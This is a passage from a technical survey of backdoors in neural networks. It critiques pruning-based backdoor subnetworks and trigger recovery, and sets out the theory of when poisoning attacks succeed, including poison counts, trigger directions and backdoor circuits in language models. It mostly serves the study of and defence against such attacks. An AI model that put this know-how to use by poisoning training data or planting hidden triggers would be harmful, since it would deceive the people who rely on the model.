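where *E* is the error on the training data, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and α runs from 0 to 1. The first term is the highest error on the straight line between the two sets of weights, and the second is the average error at its ends. Suppose the error is 0.88 after pruning and 0.68 after fine-tuning, and never exceeds 0.88 in between. The score is then 0.88 − 0.78 = 0.10. Chen and colleagues argue that without a backdoor the errors should be about equal all along the line, which gives a score near zero. In their experiments the score peaked at the subnetwork with the highest attack success rate in the extreme range.

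The example also shows a weakness in the score. Because the line includes its endpoints, the score is always at least half the difference between their errors. Any pruned network that improves quickly when fine-tuned will therefore score well, whatever the reason for its high error.

### Recovering the trigger from what is left

Chen and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the trigger from the sparse subnetwork. As in *Neural Cleanse*, they took the suspected target to be the class that could be reached with the smallest added pattern. They ran the search on 100 images of random noise, so they needed no real data. The table compares patterns recovered from the full network with those from the sparse one. The percentages are the patterns' attack success rates, and "wrong class" means the search identified a class the attacker had not chosen.

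| Network and data | Trigger | Full network | Sparse subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 | grey patch | 71.4% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 | coloured patch | 48.0% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 | patch with correct labels | 9.6% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 | slight warping | 40.1% | 96.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | coloured patch | 33.6% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | coloured patch | 13.0% (wrong class) | 81.8% |
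| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | coloured patch | 13.7% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-100 | coloured patch | 13.8% | 98.7% |
| ResNet-18, part of ImageNet | coloured patch | 9.8% (wrong class) | 98.7% |
| ResNet-20s, German traffic signs | coloured patch | 54.0% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-20s, faces (1,283 people) | coloured patch | 6.2% (wrong class) | 67.0% |

The sparse subnetwork did better in every comparison and always identified the correct class. For the warping attack, Chen and colleagues had to leave out the random noise that the attack normally adds, because otherwise the search failed on both networks.

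Later work has also recovered triggers without data, but by reading the weights rather than isolating a subnetwork. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models.

### Trigger detector or constant answer

A network that classifies every image as class 1, the attacker's target, also has a 100% attack success rate and chance-level clean accuracy, even though it contains no trigger detector. To show that a sparse subnetwork carries the backdoor, researchers need to know how often the subnetwork outputs the target class when the trigger is absent. Chen and colleagues do not report that figure.

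Their accuracy figures rule out a subnetwork that always gives the same answer, which would have scored exactly 100% attack success and 10% clean accuracy, but not one that nearly always does. If the subnetwork put 94.49% of all images in class 1, with or without the trigger, its attack success rate would be 94.49%. About a tenth of those images belong to class 1, which gives 9.45 points of clean accuracy. It would reach 11.38% by getting 35% of the images it put in other classes right.

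The Trojan score can't distinguish a backdoor from a network stuck on one answer, because such a network also has a high error that a few steps of fine-tuning would reduce. The fact that the search identified the attacker's class doesn't distinguish them either, since a network biased towards class 1 would also need the smallest pattern for class 1. Such a bias could favour the attacker's class because relabelling 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images makes that class the most common label, and therefore the best constant guess. This explanation doesn't apply to the attack that leaves labels correct, where Chen and colleagues still located the subnetwork in seven of ten runs.

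The high success rates of the recovered patterns would be strong evidence if they were measured on the full backdoored network, where a pattern learned from a broken subnetwork would be unlikely to work by accident. But Chen and colleagues do not say which network classified the test images, and their comparison with a sparse ImageNet network gives reason for doubt. That network had low clean accuracy and a low attack success rate, yet searching it produced a pattern with a 99.6% success rate for class 5, which the attacker had not chosen.

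Some results count against the possibility that the subnetwork gives nearly every image the same label. When Chen and colleagues repeated the search on real photographs, the smallest pattern that made the subnetwork classify them as class 1 had a size of 40.4, compared with 174.6 for the full network. The search penalizes size, so if the subnetwork already put nearly every photograph in class 1, the pattern should have shrunk towards zero, though the search may have stopped too early for that. They also pruned a network trained on clean data. The pattern sizes for its ten classes ranged from 240 to 476, and no class stood out as a default label would. Random pruning produced no winning Trojan ticket, so extreme sparsity alone isn't enough to create one, although a randomly pruned network might assign most images to some other class. In two of ten runs on clean data, the score signalled a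 peak although there was no backdoor.

The subnetworks probably retain some sensitivity to the trigger, but the claim that 0.05% of the weights hold a nearly intact backdoor is less certain than it appears from the headline numbers. Running the subnetworks once on untriggered test images would settle whether it holds.

Yu and colleagues did make this check in a language model. Their small circuit for the refusal backdoor refused 100% of triggered prompts and about 0% of clean ones. The training objective did not force this result, because it rewarded the circuit for departing from the model's normal answers on clean prompts, which a circuit that always refused would also have done.

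They also came across the opposite error, in which the backdoor stops working only because the whole model does. In one variant of their method, removing 0.10% of the neurons cut the attack success rate to zero, but it also cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 72.5% to zero.

### Silent neurons with large weights

Liu and colleagues' results with their pruning defense and Chen and colleagues' results in *Quarantine* appear to contradict each other, but both can be right because the two procedures remove different things. Liu and colleagues' pruning destroyed the backdoor in an ordinary face network and preserved clean accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' networks, the attack still succeeded after pruning had destroyed clean accuracy.

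The trigger detector from the earlier example, ReLU(5*p* − 4), outputs zero on every clean image, so pruning by activity removes it at once. Magnitude pruning keeps it until late because its weights are large. The reverse happens to a neuron that receives an input of about 20 on every clean image and multiplies it by 0.1. Magnitude pruning soon cuts its small input weight, but activity pruning keeps the neuron because it outputs about 2 on every clean image.

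Being inactive on clean images does not make a neuron's weights shrink during poisoned training, because the poisoned examples still activate it. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that backdoor filters tend to have large weights. Magnitude pruning should therefore remove most such backdoors late, though it could remove those with small weights sooner.

Liu and colleagues pruned whole channels in one layer of a finished network, without retraining between cuts. Chen and colleagues pruned individual weights throughout the network and retrained on poisoned data after each round except the last, so the remaining weights could relearn the backdoor each time. Their subnetwork is therefore better evidence of how few weights can hold a backdoor than of which weights held it in the original network.

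In the lottery-ticket literature, "magnitude-based pruning" means pruning by the size of the weights. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, use the same term for a different method, which ranks filters by the size of their activations. They test their attack against this second method.

### Backdoored tickets in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and send their weights to a server, which combines them. Smaller networks require less communication, so some systems exchange lottery tickets. In *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning with Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2021) asked whether these tickets are harder to backdoor. They trained two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 5% of the data poisoned, and pruned 30%, 50% or 70% of the channels early in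 training.

Yin and colleagues retrained the pruned networks on poisoned data before measuring attack success. With 70% of the channels removed, attack success rates were within about three percentage points of those for the unpruned networks, and in one case rose from 95.59% to 96.69%. This shows that a network with 30% of the channels can learn the backdoor, but not that the backdoor survived pruning. Clean accuracy was measured after retraining the pruned network on clean data instead, so the clean accuracy and attack success figures describe different networks.

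Yin and colleagues then compared which channels survived in a clean network and in a backdoored one. Both started from the same random seed, so only the poisoned data differed. The channels most important to the clean network usually survived in the backdoored one too, and the share that survived rose with the channels' importance. They use this to explain why the backdoored ticket still classifies clean images well.

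Over all channels, the two masks agreed on 58% to 80% of their entries, but these figures overstate the overlap because two random masks also agree often. If two random masks each remove a share *p* of the channels, their expected agreement is p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% at 50% pruning and 58% at 30% or 70% pruning. At 70% pruning, most of the measured values were between 74% and 78%, well above chance. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was the exception, with agreement at or near chance (58% with one trigger and 62% with the other).

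The poisoned data affected which channels were chosen. Yin and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among ten simulated devices and poisoned the data of a few. Although every device had different images, the tickets from the poisoned devices were visibly less similar to the clean tickets than the clean tickets were to one another.

None of this shows that the shared channels carry the backdoor. Both networks have to classify clean images, which is enough to explain why they keep the same important channels. To test whether the backdoor depends on the shared channels, the researchers would have had to remove the shared and unshared channels separately and measure attack success after each removal.

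### How small a backdoor can be

An attacker who edits a trained network by hand can choose how many neurons to change, so these attacks give a direct idea of how few are enough for a backdoor. Hong and colleagues altered a few filters and between 3% and 10% of the neurons in each fully connected layer. Across four image datasets, their backdoors succeeded on at least 96% of images containing the trigger and lowered clean accuracy by at most about three percentage points.

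They looked for neurons that the network could lose with almost no effect on accuracy. Active neurons can meet that condition, so the attack doesn't necessarily rely on dormant neurons, although they describe it as using neurons that would "otherwise go unused". They also avoided filters with low activity on clean inputs. In their tests against fine-pruning, the attack success rate stayed at 81% or more. Because the attackers chose the neurons themselves, the result doesn't show which neurons a backdoor learned through poisoned training would use.

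For backdoors that models learned from data, the size of the subnetwork depends on whether the goal is to reproduce the backdoor or to stop it. In Yu and colleagues' Llama model, reproducing the refusal backdoor took about four times as many neurons as stopping it. They also isolated circuits for two other backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests, and its circuit contained 1.7% of the neurons in Llama and 3.2% in Qwen. The other made the model misclassify text in a poetic style, and its circuit contained 8.9% in Llama but only 1.2% in Qwen. The more abstract trigger, poetic style, therefore did not consistently need more neurons. Each percentage is an upper limit on the minimum size, because a better search might find a smaller circuit.

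Percentages of neurons and of weights aren't comparable. A neuron that had a thousand incoming weights still counts as one neuron if pruning leaves it only one, so 0.05% of the weights may be spread across a much larger share of the neurons.

Size can also mean rank, the number of independent directions in which a weight matrix acts. Yu and colleagues planted their backdoors with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps the original matrix *W* fixed and learns an update *BA*. *A* compresses the input to *r* numbers and *B* expands them again, so the update has rank at most *r*. With *r* = 16, as in their experiments, the update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, less than 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the original matrix. These updates contained the backdoor and everything else the model learned in that round of fine-tuning.

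Even within LoRA updates, a trigger's effects seem to be concentrated in a few places. *LoRAScan* (2026) reports that prompts containing a trigger cause unusually large spikes in the compressed representation, at a small number of token positions and in a small subset of the updated matrices. Monitoring only those matrices detected triggers better than monitoring all the updated ones. The spikes show where a trigger is easy to detect, but the backdoor may also depend on matrices without spikes.

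*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) is mainly about backdoors designed to stay inactive until someone compresses the model. For comparison, the researchers also compressed models with ordinary backdoors, replacing the last layer's weight matrix with a low-rank approximation that keeps only its strongest directions. In an image network with 200 classes, they reduced the rank from 200 to 190, 150 and 100. The ordinary backdoors kept working at every rank tested, both in this network and on two other datasets. This bears on whether backdoors occupy leftover capacity, because the compression should have removed any that depended on the layer's weakest directions.

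### Whether the room was idle

Recognizing a trigger evidently takes little of a network's capacity. Evidence from edited networks and language-model circuits supports this without relying on the disputed subnetworks in *Quarantine*. This is also to be expected, since recognizing one fixed patch is much simpler than distinguishing ten kinds of object.

The earlier stages of Chen and colleagues' pruning hint that the backdoor does not occupy idle capacity, although this is hard to establish. The network classified clean images about as well without the first 90% of the weights, and removing them did not weaken the backdoor either. If the backdoor had been stored in weights that the clean task did not need, this pruning should have weakened it, unless the backdoor moved to other weights during retraining.

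The last surviving weights may serve the clean task as well as the trigger, even though clean accuracy later collapses, because they may be far too few for the clean task, which is harder. Researchers could test whether the clean task needs those weights by deleting only them from the full network. If the backdoor failed and clean accuracy held, the clean task does not need them. The test matters because a small circuit can lie mostly within a larger one. In Yu and colleagues' work, most of the small refusal circuit also belonged to the large circuit that preserved the model's normal abilities.

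Iwahana and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning revived backdoors they had pruned, so a subnetwork that can carry the backdoor may not be the only part that does. Training can also influence where the backdoor forms. *Trap and Replace* (2022) describes a defense in which the network also learns to reconstruct the input image while it trains on poisoned data. The backdoor then forms mostly in a small part of the network that the defender can replace.

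Neurons that the clean task doesn't need after the attack may still have contributed to it before the attack. Yin and colleagues' pairs of networks, identical except for the poisoned data, are well suited to checking this. The missing step is to identify the channels that the backdoor depends on in the poisoned network and measure how active and how important the same channels are in its clean counterpart.

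## When a learning problem has room for a backdoor

Hand-edited networks and isolated circuits show that particular networks had room for a backdoor, but not why they had it. Manoj and Blum proved when a backdoor is possible in a simplified setting. In that setting, whether there is room for one depends on the data and the trigger as well as the model.

### The attacker, the learner and the trigger

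The task is to sort inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Clean inputs come from a distribution D, and a true classifier h∗ gives each input its correct label. The learner chooses from a class H of classifiers, for instance all linear classifiers with a given number of weights. It uses empirical risk minimization, returning a classifier from H with as few training errors as possible. If several tie, it may return any of them. Manoj and Blum assume that h∗ belongs to H, so the learner can always fit the clean data perfectly.

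They describe a trigger as a patch function, which alters each input without changing its true label. A sticker on a stop sign meets this condition, because the sign is still a stop sign. Without the condition, an attacker could "succeed" by replacing the stop sign with a speed-limit sign, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. For a linear classifier, adding a fixed vector parallel to the boundary between the classes never changes the true label. Adding a vector shorter than the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest clean input, doesn't change the true label of any clean input.

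The attacker knows the distribution and the true classifier. They choose a target label *t*, a patch function and a number *m*. They then take *m* random inputs from the other class, apply the patch, label the results *t* and add them to the clean training set. The attack succeeds if two things hold:

- Some classifier in H fits all the clean and poisoned examples without error.
- With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's classifier assigns *t* to at least a share 1 − ε of new triggered inputs from the other class, however many clean examples the learner has.

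If the clean training set is large enough, the resulting classifier is also accurate on new clean inputs.

### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum measure the room for a backdoor by how much a classifier can learn on top of the clean task. The memorization capacity is at least *k* if there are *k* non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k, none of them overlapping, with the following property. For every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, the class H contains a classifier ĥ such that

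ĥ(x) = b_i for every x in X_i, and Pr over x ∼ D of [ĥ(x) = h∗(x)] = 1

The capacity is the largest *k* for which this is possible. It is the maximum number of separate sets of inputs that can receive arbitrary labels while the classifier remains correct on clean data.

Under the second condition, the sets must be irrelevant to the clean task, because if clean inputs fell into X_i with positive probability, at least one of the two labels for X_i would make the classifier wrong on some of them. Memorizing in this sense therefore differs from memorizing rare but genuine examples, which belong to the clean data. To determine whether a certain kind of trigger can work, Manoj and Blum count only the sets that such triggers can produce. Each of these sets consists of all the triggered versions of the inputs in one class.

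The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is an older measure of flexibility. A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Straight lines in a plane can shatter three points that form a triangle, but no set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

Memorization capacity cannot exceed the VC dimension. If a class can memorize *k* sets, then taking one point from each gives *k* points that it can label in every possible way, so it shatters them. But memorization capacity can be much lower, because the VC dimension does not depend on the clean task. A class may be able to label a thousand points arbitrarily but be unable to memorize even one set while classifying the clean data correctly.

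### Why the capacity decides whether an attack can work

Manoj and Blum proved that an attack is possible if the capacity is at least one. If a trigger turns the inputs of one class into a memorizable set, then by definition H contains a classifier that labels the whole set *t* and agrees with h∗ on clean data. That classifier makes no errors on the combined training set, so a learner that minimizes training errors must also return a classifier that makes none.

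The learner's classifier must also respond to the trigger on new inputs. A standard result in learning theory covers this step. If *m* is at least of the order of

(VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H that fits all *m* examples errs on at most a share ε of new examples from the same source. Here the source is triggered inputs labelled *t*, so "no error" means that the attack succeeds. The attack success rate is therefore at least 1 − ε. The same result applied to the clean examples gives high clean accuracy.

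With a capacity of *k*, an attacker can plant *k* backdoors at once. The *k* sets can take any combination of labels, so the attacker can choose a different target label for each trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed per trigger barely rises, because log(1/δ) becomes log(k/δ). In this theorem, extra capacity doesn't make a single backdoor easier to plant, since one memorizable set is enough.

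Conversely, if the capacity is zero, no attack works at every level of accuracy. Let *p* be the probability that a clean input looks like a triggered one. If *p* is above zero, obeying the trigger lowers clean accuracy. For example, if *p* is 25% and the classifier assigns the attacker's label to 80% of those inputs, it is wrong on 20% of all clean data. This formalizes NIST's point that a trigger has to be rare in normal use. If *p* is zero, the triggered inputs form an irrelevant set. The true classifier gives that set one label and the attacker's classifier gives it the other, so the set is memorizable and the capacity is at least one, which contradicts the assumption that it is zero.

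### Why the number of poisoned examples matters

The required number of poisoned examples does not depend on the size of the clean training set. For a class with a VC dimension of 100 and an attacker who wants a 95% attack success rate with 99% probability, the formula gives about 2,100 poisoned examples, ignoring a constant factor. That is equal to 2.1% of a clean training set of 100,000 examples, or 0.0021% of one with 100 million.

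More clean data doesn't dilute the attack because the learner can fit the poisoned examples without making any extra error on clean ones. Fitting them therefore lowers its training error even when they are a tiny minority. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents can backdoor language models of different sizes, though the theorem doesn't cover those models.

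The formula gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples, which may be far more than an attacker needs. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that this number becomes very large when the attacker wants a very small failure rate. They proved that a single poisoned example can suffice if it is strong enough.

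The result also depends on how the learner treats a small minority of its data. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke and Mahmoody, 2022) shows that when an attacker controls a share η of the training data, the best possible learner has an error of the order of VC(H) · η. In the example with 100 million clean examples, η is about 0.2%. The bound covers ordinary test inputs, so it does not directly limit the attack success rate.

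A different learner, one that uses voting, can resist a small number of poisoned examples. Suppose it splits its data into 10,000 parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. The 2,100 poisoned examples can affect at most 2,100 of the classifiers, which is too few to change the result if the others agree. A larger training set would mean more classifiers, so an attacker would need more poisoned examples to change the result.

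### Three cases

Linear classifiers have room for a backdoor when the clean data leave some directions unused. This happens when each input consists of *d* numbers but all clean inputs lie in a subspace of *s* < *d* dimensions. In the handwritten digits that Gu and colleagues used, for example, the corner pixels are always dark. A weight on one of these pixels multiplies zero on every clean input, so it can take any value without changing a clean prediction.

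If the clean scores lie between −5 and 5 and the trigger raises an always-dark pixel from 0 to 1, a weight of 10 on that pixel makes every triggered score positive, and a weight of −10 makes every triggered score negative. Each of the *d* − *s* perpendicular directions outside the subspace can have its own trigger and weight, so the memorization capacity is at least *d* − *s*. If 100 of the 784 pixels in a digit image are always dark, a linear classifier has room for at least 100 backdoors. Peinemann and colleagues proved a related result for linear models trained with a penalty on large weights. If the poisoned example lies in a direction in which clean data have no component, the poisoned model gives the same outputs on clean inputs as a model trained only on clean data.

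The attacker doesn't need to know which directions are unused, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any small subspace chosen beforehand. If a random trigger in *d* dimensions has length 1, the part of it inside the data's *s*-dimensional subspace has length about √(*s*/*d*). That part could change the true label, so it has to be shorter than the margin γ, which requires *d* to be larger than about *s*/γ².

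The original proof required *d* to be on the order of s · log(s/δ)/γ². Manoj (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, reduced this to (s + log(1/δ))/γ². With *s* = 100, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the requirement falls from about 92,000 dimensions to about 10,500, again ignoring constant factors.

The same linear classifiers have no room for a backdoor when clean data fill a solid region. Manoj and Blum considered a convex body, a solid shape without dents or holes, and assumed that clean inputs can fall anywhere inside it. Each classifier's boundary passes through the origin. Any boundary other than the true one would misclassify some part of the body, and clean inputs fall in that part with positive probability. Only h∗ is right on all clean data, so the capacity is zero. In 1,000 dimensions, these classifiers have 1,000 weights and a VC dimension of 1,000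 whether the data fill a solid region or lie in a subspace, so neither number determines whether there is room for a backdoor.

In practice, a capacity of zero may offer little protection. Suppose *x* is spread evenly between −1 and 1, *y* is spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, and the true label is the sign of *x*. The data fill a thin rectangle, so the capacity is zero. But a classifier that uses the sign of *x* + 2*y* is wrong on only 0.5% of clean inputs. A trigger that adds 1 to *y* raises *x* + 2*y* by 2, which is enough to make the classifier label every negative input positive.

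This backdoored classifier makes fewer training errors than the true one once the poisoned examples number more than 0.5% of the clean ones. The fraction matters because fitting the poisoned examples means misclassifying some clean ones, so *unused* is a matter of degree. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) reports a graded version of the same idea for linear and similar classifiers, in which the most effective trigger direction is the one where the clean data vary least.

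Some problems have room for a backdoor even though clean data fill the whole input space. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learner can use any function that switches between −1 and +1 at most seven times. The true label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 above it, which takes one switch. The learner can use the other six switches to label the exact values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 as +1, since each exception takes one switch up and one back down. Clean accuracy stays at 100% because any exact value has zero probability of being drawn. In general, the capacity is at least half the number of spare switches, rounded down.

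This room for a backdoor would be hard to exploit. A classifier with a limited number of switches can make exceptions for only a limited number of exact values, so the trigger would have to replace the whole input with one of those values. Real triggers, such as a sticker or a phrase, leave most of the input intact, so linear classifiers with unused directions are a better model of them.

### An unused direction without an unused neuron

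The last layer of a neural network is a linear classifier whose inputs are the activations of the layer before it. Those activations can have unused directions too. A dormant neuron provides one, but a layer can have an unused direction even when all its neurons are active.

Consider two neurons that both output *u* on clean inputs, where *u* ranges from 1 to 5. The correct label is positive when *u* is above 3. The network computes the score

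4h₁ − 2h₂ − 6

where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two neurons. On a clean input the score is 4*u* − 2*u* − 6 = 2*u* − 6, which has the correct sign. Now suppose a trigger raises the first output to *u* + 1 and lowers the second to *u* − 1. The score becomes

4(u + 1) − 2(u − 1) − 6 = 2u

This is always positive, so the trigger flips every negative input, where *u* is between 1 and 3.

Neither neuron is dormant, since both output at least 1 on every clean input. Pruning the second neuron leaves a score of 4h₁ − 6, which misclassifies clean inputs with *u* between 1.5 and 3. It doesn't stop the attack, because the triggered score becomes 4*u* − 2, which is still positive. Pruning the first neuron leaves −2h₂ − 6, which is always negative. This stops the attack but misclassifies every clean positive input.

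Rewriting the score shows where the backdoor is:

(h₁ + h₂) + 3(h₁ − h₂) − 6

The clean task uses the sum of the outputs. Their difference is zero on every clean input, so its coefficient can take any value without affecting clean predictions. The trigger makes the difference 2, which adds 6 to the score. With a coefficient of −3, the clean scores would be the same, but the triggered score would be 2*u* − 12, which is always negative. The triggered inputs can therefore receive either label, as the definition of memorization capacity requires.

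Setting the coefficient to 0 removes the backdoor and leaves the clean scores unchanged. It changes the two weights from 4 and −2 to 1 and 1. This repair keeps both neurons and changes only how the network combines them.

Fine-tuning the two weights on clean data would not produce the repair. The gradient on each weight is proportional to its neuron's output, and the two outputs are equal on clean inputs, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step. The gap between them stays at 6, and the trigger still adds 6 to the score. This is similar to the zero-gradient argument for dormant neurons, except that here both neurons are active and receive gradients, while the gradient along the unused direction is zero. As with a dormant neuron, fine-tuning could still weaken the backdoor in other ways.

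A layer of *n* neurons whose clean activations span *s* dimensions has *n* − *s* unused directions, even if every neuron is active. This may help explain why Iwahana and colleagues had more success with a defense that targeted a direction than with one that pruned neurons. But activations in real networks rarely stay exactly within a subspace, so real backdoors are more likely to use directions in which clean activations vary a little, as in the thin rectangle.

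### Constraints that remove the room

A learner can sometimes expose a backdoor by limiting the size of its weights. In the two-neuron example, the weights 4 and −2 form a vector of length 4.5, while the weights 1 and 1 give the same clean scores with a length of only 1.4. The backdoor needs larger weights to amplify the trigger's effect, as the channels that Zheng and colleagues pruned did.

Manoj and Blum proved a general version for linear classifiers. They assume that every clean input is at least a distance γ from the boundary and that the trigger moves an input by at most γ. The classifier must score every positive example at least 1 and every negative example at most −1, using a weight vector no longer than 1/γ. A classifier can meet these conditions on clean data alone. To fit the poisoned examples as well, it would have to score some negative input at most −1 and the triggered version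 of that input at least 1, so the trigger would have to raise the score by at least 2. Since the trigger moves the input by at most γ, the weight vector would need a length of at least 2/γ, which is twice the limit.

With enough clean and poisoned examples, the learner therefore cannot eliminate all training errors, and the remaining errors show that the data have been corrupted. This defense requires the learner to know the margin of the clean data in advance. The errors don't show which examples the attacker added, and the proof does not apply if the trigger moves inputs by 2γ or more.

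Manoj and Blum also tried a related defense, adversarial training, on a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. This method replaces each training image with the worst small alteration of it that the trainer can find, so the network learns to ignore small changes. The trigger was a faint X in the top left corner, and the attacker wanted the network to label any image containing it as 0.

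| Poisoned share of training data | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, ordinary training | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attack success, adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Training error, ordinary training | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Training error, adversarial training | 2% | 7% | 17% | 22% | 33% |

Under adversarial training, the training error was about two or three percentage points above the share of poisoned examples. This suggests that the network fitted almost none of the poisoned examples. The same architecture fitted them easily under ordinary training, so it had the capacity to learn the trigger, but adversarial training prevented it from doing so. The defense raised the error on clean test images from 1% to between 2% and 6%. It also relies on the trigger being small enough to be among the alterations that the network learns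 to ignore.

A defender can also try to find the poisoned examples and delete them. Manoj and Blum proved that this filtering is nearly equivalent to learning a classifier that resists every allowed trigger. If a defender can filter out enough of the poisoned examples, adversarial training on the rest produces a robust classifier. Conversely, a defender with a robust learning method can split the data in half, train a classifier on each half and use it to check the other half. A robust classifier gives a triggered input its true label, so the defender can detect poisoned examples by their conflicting labels. The proofs assume that the defender knows which triggers are possible and has plenty of clean data, and that the fraction of poisoned examples is limited (at most a third in one direction and a sixth in the other).

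Capacity also affects whether a defender can recognize a trigger when it arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who can replace a classifier with any other from the same class of functions. The attacker must change the classifier's output on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, and can change it on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original classifier with a random input or the altered classifier with the trigger, and must tell which pair it is.

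With unlimited computing power, the defender can do this reliably only if ε is small compared with 1/VC(H). Suppose the class can label 100 equally likely inputs in every possible way. An attacker can flip the label of one input, changing only 1% of the answers. The altered classifier is as plausible as the original, so the defender has no evidence of the change. This result concerns the total flexibility of the class, whereas memorization capacity concerns the flexibility left after learning the clean task.

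### From the theorem to neural networks

Manoj and Blum caution that their results don't automatically apply to neural networks, because the VC dimension does not explain how well such networks generalize. Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies that a network with a little over 100,000 parameters can fit any labelling of 50,000 images, so its VC dimension is at least 50,000. For a 95% attack success rate, the formula would then require about a million poisoned images, 20 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. But Min and colleagues' patch trigger worked almost every time with about 500 poisoned images, 1% of that training set.

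The theorem is therefore more useful for showing that a backdoor can exist than for predicting how many poisoned examples it takes. It guarantees that H contains a classifier with both behaviours and that a perfect error minimizer would return one like it. Gradient descent may not reach the minimum, and even if it does, the formula does not determine what the network learns from only a few hundred poisoned examples. A very flexible network could fit each of them as a separate exception and fail to respond to the trigger on new images. In practice, networks usually learn the trigger, so something about training must favour that solution.

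Even when some clean labels are wrong, a backdoor attack on a linear classifier still works if the clean data leave a direction unused, because the classifier can fit the poisoned examples without doing worse on the clean ones. For the best possible learner, however, mislabelled data weaken the guarantee considerably. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the error the attacker can add is then of the order of √(VC(H) · η), ignoring logarithmic factors, and that the learner has to make some random choices to keep it that low. In the earlier example with 100 million clean examples, the figure rises from about 0.2% to about 4.6%.

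Memorization capacity is also the same for a faint trigger and a conspicuous one, as long as neither changes the true label. Seddik and Seddik (2026) note in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* that results of this kind do not show how strong a trigger has to be at a given poison fraction.

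## How strong a trigger must be

A trigger's strength matters to an attacker because people are more likely to notice a strong trigger. Several analyses since Manoj and Blum's treat the trigger as a fixed vector added to each poisoned input and measure its strength by the vector's length. The strength an attacker needs depends on the vector's direction, the poison fraction and how the model learns.

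### Overlap with clean data

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) studies a problem with two classes, 0 and 1. The attacker adds the same vector to a random share of the training inputs and labels them 0. The attack counts as successful only if, as the training data grows, the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs falls as fast as a clean model's error on clean inputs.

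The triggered inputs form a shifted copy of the clean data. Where the copy overlaps the original, the same input could be a clean example of class 1 or a triggered example labelled 0, and no classifier can be right about both. Wang and colleagues' error bounds therefore have two parts. One is the ordinary error of learning from a limited sample, which shrinks with more data. The other comes from the overlap, and only a better trigger can reduce it. A longer trigger moves the copy further away. For a given length, the best direction is the one in which the density of the clean data falls fastest.

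If each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, that direction is the one with the smallest variance, σ². The density at a distance *r* from the centre then falls like exp(−r²/2σ²). If a clean model's error shrinks like n^(−γ) with *n* training examples, the overlap must shrink at least as fast, so r² must grow in proportion to σ² · γ · ln n. Going from 10,000 training examples to 100 million doubles ln n, so the trigger must be about 1.4 times as long if the poison fraction stays the same. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the trigger needs to be only a tenth as long.

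Clean data that lie in a subspace have no variance in the directions outside it, so any shift in one of those directions leaves no overlap between clean and triggered data. Wang and colleagues proved that a trigger in such a direction succeeds at any length above zero.

This theorem does not account for the large weights that very faint triggers need. In the earlier example of an always-dark pixel, a weight of 10 was enough because the trigger raised the pixel from 0 to 1. If the trigger raised it only to 0.01, the weight would have to be 1,000. Weight decay discourages such large weights, and the limit on weight length that Manoj and Blum considered would rule them out.

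Wang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They put a small square in the corner of 5% of the training images and varied its brightness on a scale with a maximum of 255.

| Brightness of the square | 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, attack success | 72% | 91% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Handwritten digits, clean accuracy | 82% | 89% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
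| CIFAR-10, attack success | 51% | 62% | 80% | 87% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 82% | 81% | 87% | 90% | 93% |

The corner of a digit image is always dark, so under the theorem even the faintest square would work as a trigger, given enough data and a flexible enough learner. The trained network responded to faint squares less reliably than that, and it also lost accuracy on clean images. It still responded to faint squares more often than the CIFAR-10 network did. This fits the theory, since the corners of photographs vary, but the tasks and the sizes of the squares also differed, which could explain the gap.

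The attack success rate also rose with the fraction of the data that was poisoned. With a square of brightness 5 on the digits, it was 41% when 0.1% of the data was poisoned, 92% at 1% and 98% at 5%. The theory can't predict these differences because it holds the fraction fixed while the training set grows. Wang and colleagues left open what happens as the fraction approaches zero.

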